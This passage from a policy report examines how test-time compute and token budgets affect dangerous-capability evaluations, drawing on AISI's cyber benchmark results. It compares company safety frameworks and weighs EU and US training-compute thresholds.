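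Suppose a developer assesses a model and finds it below every threshold. A year later the model is unchanged, but tokens cost a quarter as much and a new harness lets it work ten times longer. It's not obvious that any of the frameworks would require a new assessment.

OpenAI's framework comes closest because it applies to "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. Its examples are letting users fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding significant new features. A product mode that ran many attempts in parallel would probably count as such a feature, but a price cut or a customer-built harness might not. OpenAI also says it watches for new elicitation techniques and will reassess its evaluations "as needed".

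Google DeepMind reassesses a model when a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, if the change could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. The company looks for such improvements after each "post-training run", the further training that follows a model's initial training on text. Giving the same model more tokens involves no training, so it wouldn't prompt this check. Google DeepMind might still notice the change by monitoring released models, and it may test more often if progress seems to be using up the safety buffer.

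Anthropic relies mainly on regular reporting, with a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models. It also publishes a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that one it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. More test-time compute is not a listed trigger, but Anthropic can consider it in the next regular report, within six months. Anthropic has the most dependable schedule of the companies, though it says the least about how to test. The schedule only helps if the testers try larger compute budgets.

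The largest recent decision under any of these frameworks also leaves out the compute budget. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained that "with the right tools and access" Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person directing each step, but the explanation doesn't include how much computation this takes. OpenAI may not need that figure to decide on safeguards, because it requires them at this level however much computation an attack takes. But a hospital deciding how urgently to replace its old software would want to know whether such an attack costs $100 or $1 million.

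### What larger token budgets reveal

AISI has made some of the most detailed measurements of how scores on such tasks rise with the budget. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five of those attempts, the software showed the model whether each submitted answer was right, and in the other five it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and they summarised earlier work when the record grew too long.

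The table compares the budgets that published evaluations typically use with the largest ones in the study:

| Benchmark | Typical budget in tokens | Largest budget in tokens | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
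| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and results varied widely between models. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the typical budgets were already large. That does not explain the HealthBench result, where a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference.

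These gains also depend on whether something other than the model identifies the right answer. The study counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model didn't know which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models were told whether they were right and 8.3 points when they weren't. The larger figure therefore overstates what a model can do by thinking alone. It may be realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked.

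The study also used two sets of cybersecurity results that AISI had collected earlier, in which the models received feedback on whether they had succeeded. One set came from 71 exercises in which the model must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI says in its briefing that models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens. It found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, a log-linear pattern.

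The other set came from a simulated attack called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have suggested that such an attack was not yet a concern.

AISI also estimates time horizons for its cybersecurity exercises, defined here as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best recent models have a horizon of roughly two hours. With 50 million, it is about 14 hours. Newer models benefit more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress over the past year looks about 60% faster at the higher limit. Testing with a low limit therefore understates both current ability and the rate of progress.

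AISI used the low limit because, without it, the models succeed too often on the existing tasks for anyone to calculate a time horizon. The limit also makes models easier to compare. A budget that works well for ranking models can therefore be a poor choice for deciding whether one is dangerous.

One result in the briefing also bears on the critics' argument that a system's computation might grow much faster than a person's on harder problems. AISI took 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and plotted the fewest tokens any model had needed against the time a skilled person would take. The fit was a power law,

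tokens ≈ k × (human time)^b

with b between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long would then need between 5 and 10 times as many tokens. On these tasks, the models' computation grew no faster than people's working time.

This is evidence against the critics, but the chart can include only tasks that some model solved. It leaves out long tasks that needed far more tokens than anyone allowed, and such tasks would make the curve steeper. AISI's round-number summary, in which a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long one takes millions, is also steeper than its formula. With b at 1.0, the hour-long task should need only 60 times as many tokens as the one-minute task. "Thousands" could mean 90,000 and "millions" could mean 5 million, which would fit, but AISI had not published the full analysis when it released the briefing.

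AISI thinks larger budgets help most where a model can check its own work, as in programming, hacking and mathematics. If that is right, test-time compute matters more for cybersecurity thresholds than for biological ones, because a model can test code in seconds but can't learn whether a laboratory procedure works by thinking for longer. Results on HealthBench fit this explanation, although it is only one benchmark and covers medical advice rather than laboratory work.

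### A model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous once it solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 42% with 2.5 million tokens per task, and each doubling of the budget adds 3 points. Ten times the budget is about 3.3 doublings, which adds 10 points and brings the score to 52%.

Suppose also that tokens cost $5 per million and that the price falls fourfold a year, in line with the estimates discussed earlier:

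| Tokens per task | Score | Cost per task today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 42% | $12.50 | $3.13 | $0.78 |
| 25 million | 52% | $125 | $31 | $7.81 |
| 250 million | 62% | $1,250 | $313 | $78 |

A company that tested only at the smallest budget would correctly report a score below its threshold, while an outside tester with ten times the budget would correctly report one above it. The frameworks described above don't specify which result should count. If the company is worried about criminal groups, the outside tester's result is the relevant one, since a group that expects to steal thousands of dollars will pay $125 for an attempt.

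Someone with at most $12.50 to spend would have to wait about 20 months to afford the 25-million-token run. In that time, the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model, unless it has published the model's weights or someone has stolen them. A developer who plans to release weights should therefore test the model with as much compute as ordinary users will be able to afford some years later.

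The same figures can be used to estimate how large a safety buffer would need to be. If prices fall fourfold a year, they halve in six months, so an attacker with a fixed amount of money can buy twice as much, which adds 3 points. A company that tests every six months, at a budget matching its most likely attacker's, would need a 3-point buffer to cover falling prices alone. If it tested at a tenth of that budget to save money, it would need a 13-point buffer. Better harnesses and new ways of combining attempts would require a larger buffer still.

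A company could also run tests at several small compute budgets and extrapolate the curve to a larger one. If the curve flattens, as some of AISI's did, the estimate will be too high. For a risk assessor, an overestimate is usually a better mistake than relying on the small-budget results alone.

### Training-compute thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly used training compute instead to choose which models need attention. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities, and so as posing "systemic risk", unless its developer shows otherwise. Developers of such models have to evaluate them and reduce the risks. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold because of its capabilities.

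The computation customers use when they run a model doesn't count towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. But inference run during training does, as the GovAI report on inference scaling explains.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, addresses test-time compute more directly. It mentions adjusting test-time compute as one way to bring out a model's abilities in evaluations. Under the Code, evaluators should match what people misusing the model could realistically achieve. The Code also gives an increase in inference compute as an example of a change that may require a developer to update its report on a model. The three companies' frameworks contain no such explicit trigger. Neither the Code nor the frameworks set a minimum budget for test-time compute.

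California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computation used to run the model for customers. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

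These laws leave much of the detail to the companies. California requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess dangerous capabilities, but lets them choose the method. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules. Where those frameworks don't specify an evaluation budget, the two American laws don't set one.

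### Whether test-time compute undermines these thresholds

In an October 2025 report for GovAI, Toby Ord made the best-known argument that test-time compute can undermine legal thresholds based on training compute. Ord pointed out that heavy use of test-time compute could make a model trained below a threshold as capable as one trained above it. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more test-time compute and performs like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The European and Californian thresholds would both cover only the second model.

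Ord's figure is plausible but very uncertain. The report cites an estimate that increasing test-time compute tenfold is worth increasing training compute by a factor of 3 to 10. At that rate, making up for a thousandfold gap in training compute would take between 1,000 and 2 million times more test-time compute. Many models would never close such a large gap, because current methods often stop helping after a few factors of ten. Closing a tenfold gap would take only 10 to about 125 times more test-time compute, so the thresholds are least reliable for models just below them.

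Few people could afford to use this much test-time compute for everything, but Ord thinks the first danger would come from someone who used it for a few important tasks. The same reasoning complicates protecting model weights. If top performance takes a hundred times more computation per task, stolen weights are worth less to a thief who wants to run a business with them, because the thief still has to pay for that computation. But a thief who wants help with one weapon needs only a few answers, and test-time compute increases the number of models worth stealing for that purpose.

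Heavy test-time compute would also slow the spread of a new model. If each task takes a hundred times more computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, and the first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do. Governments would then have some time to examine such a system before it was in wide use. This delay helps regulators, but heavy test-time compute also weakens their thresholds.

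Ord had made a stronger claim in an earlier version from February 2025, that rapid scaling at deployment would derail governance by training-compute thresholds. The October report says that it could "potentially undermine" such measures, but that the thresholds need not be abandoned. One of Ord's reasons is that models with a lot of training also benefit from test-time compute, so the most capable models will probably still be above the thresholds. Another is that methods for using more computation reach plateaus, and getting past these takes substantial research and engineering.

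Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use the thresholds as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and shouldn't use them alone to decide on safeguards. Defenders of the thresholds had never claimed that models below them were safe. Training compute suits initial filtering because developers can estimate it before they build a model and outsiders can verify it. Test-time compute has neither advantage, because each user chooses how much to use and the amount can change every day after release.

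This is a good reply if the filter is meant to find the most capable models, but a weaker one if it is meant to find every model that can do a particular kind of harm. The ability needed to break into a certain kind of network stays roughly the same from year to year, while models trained below the threshold keep improving through better methods and cheaper test-time compute. Some of them will eventually be able to break in, and the filter will miss them even if larger models are still more capable.

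One repair Ord considers is for legislators to add a lower threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP, for models further trained to use a lot of test-time compute well. This would catch more of the models it should, but nearly all leading models now have such training, so in practice it might lower the threshold for everyone. It would also lose some of the simplicity that makes the current rule attractive.

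The other option is to regulate models based on what they can do when evaluators give them a large compute budget. Ord says the EU's existing law allows this but California's SB 53 does not. This approach would address the problem directly, but the tests are expensive. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could cost almost $89,000 for a single model at $5 per million tokens. No one will spend that on each of the thousands of models released every year, so regulators would need a cheap way to decide which ones to test.
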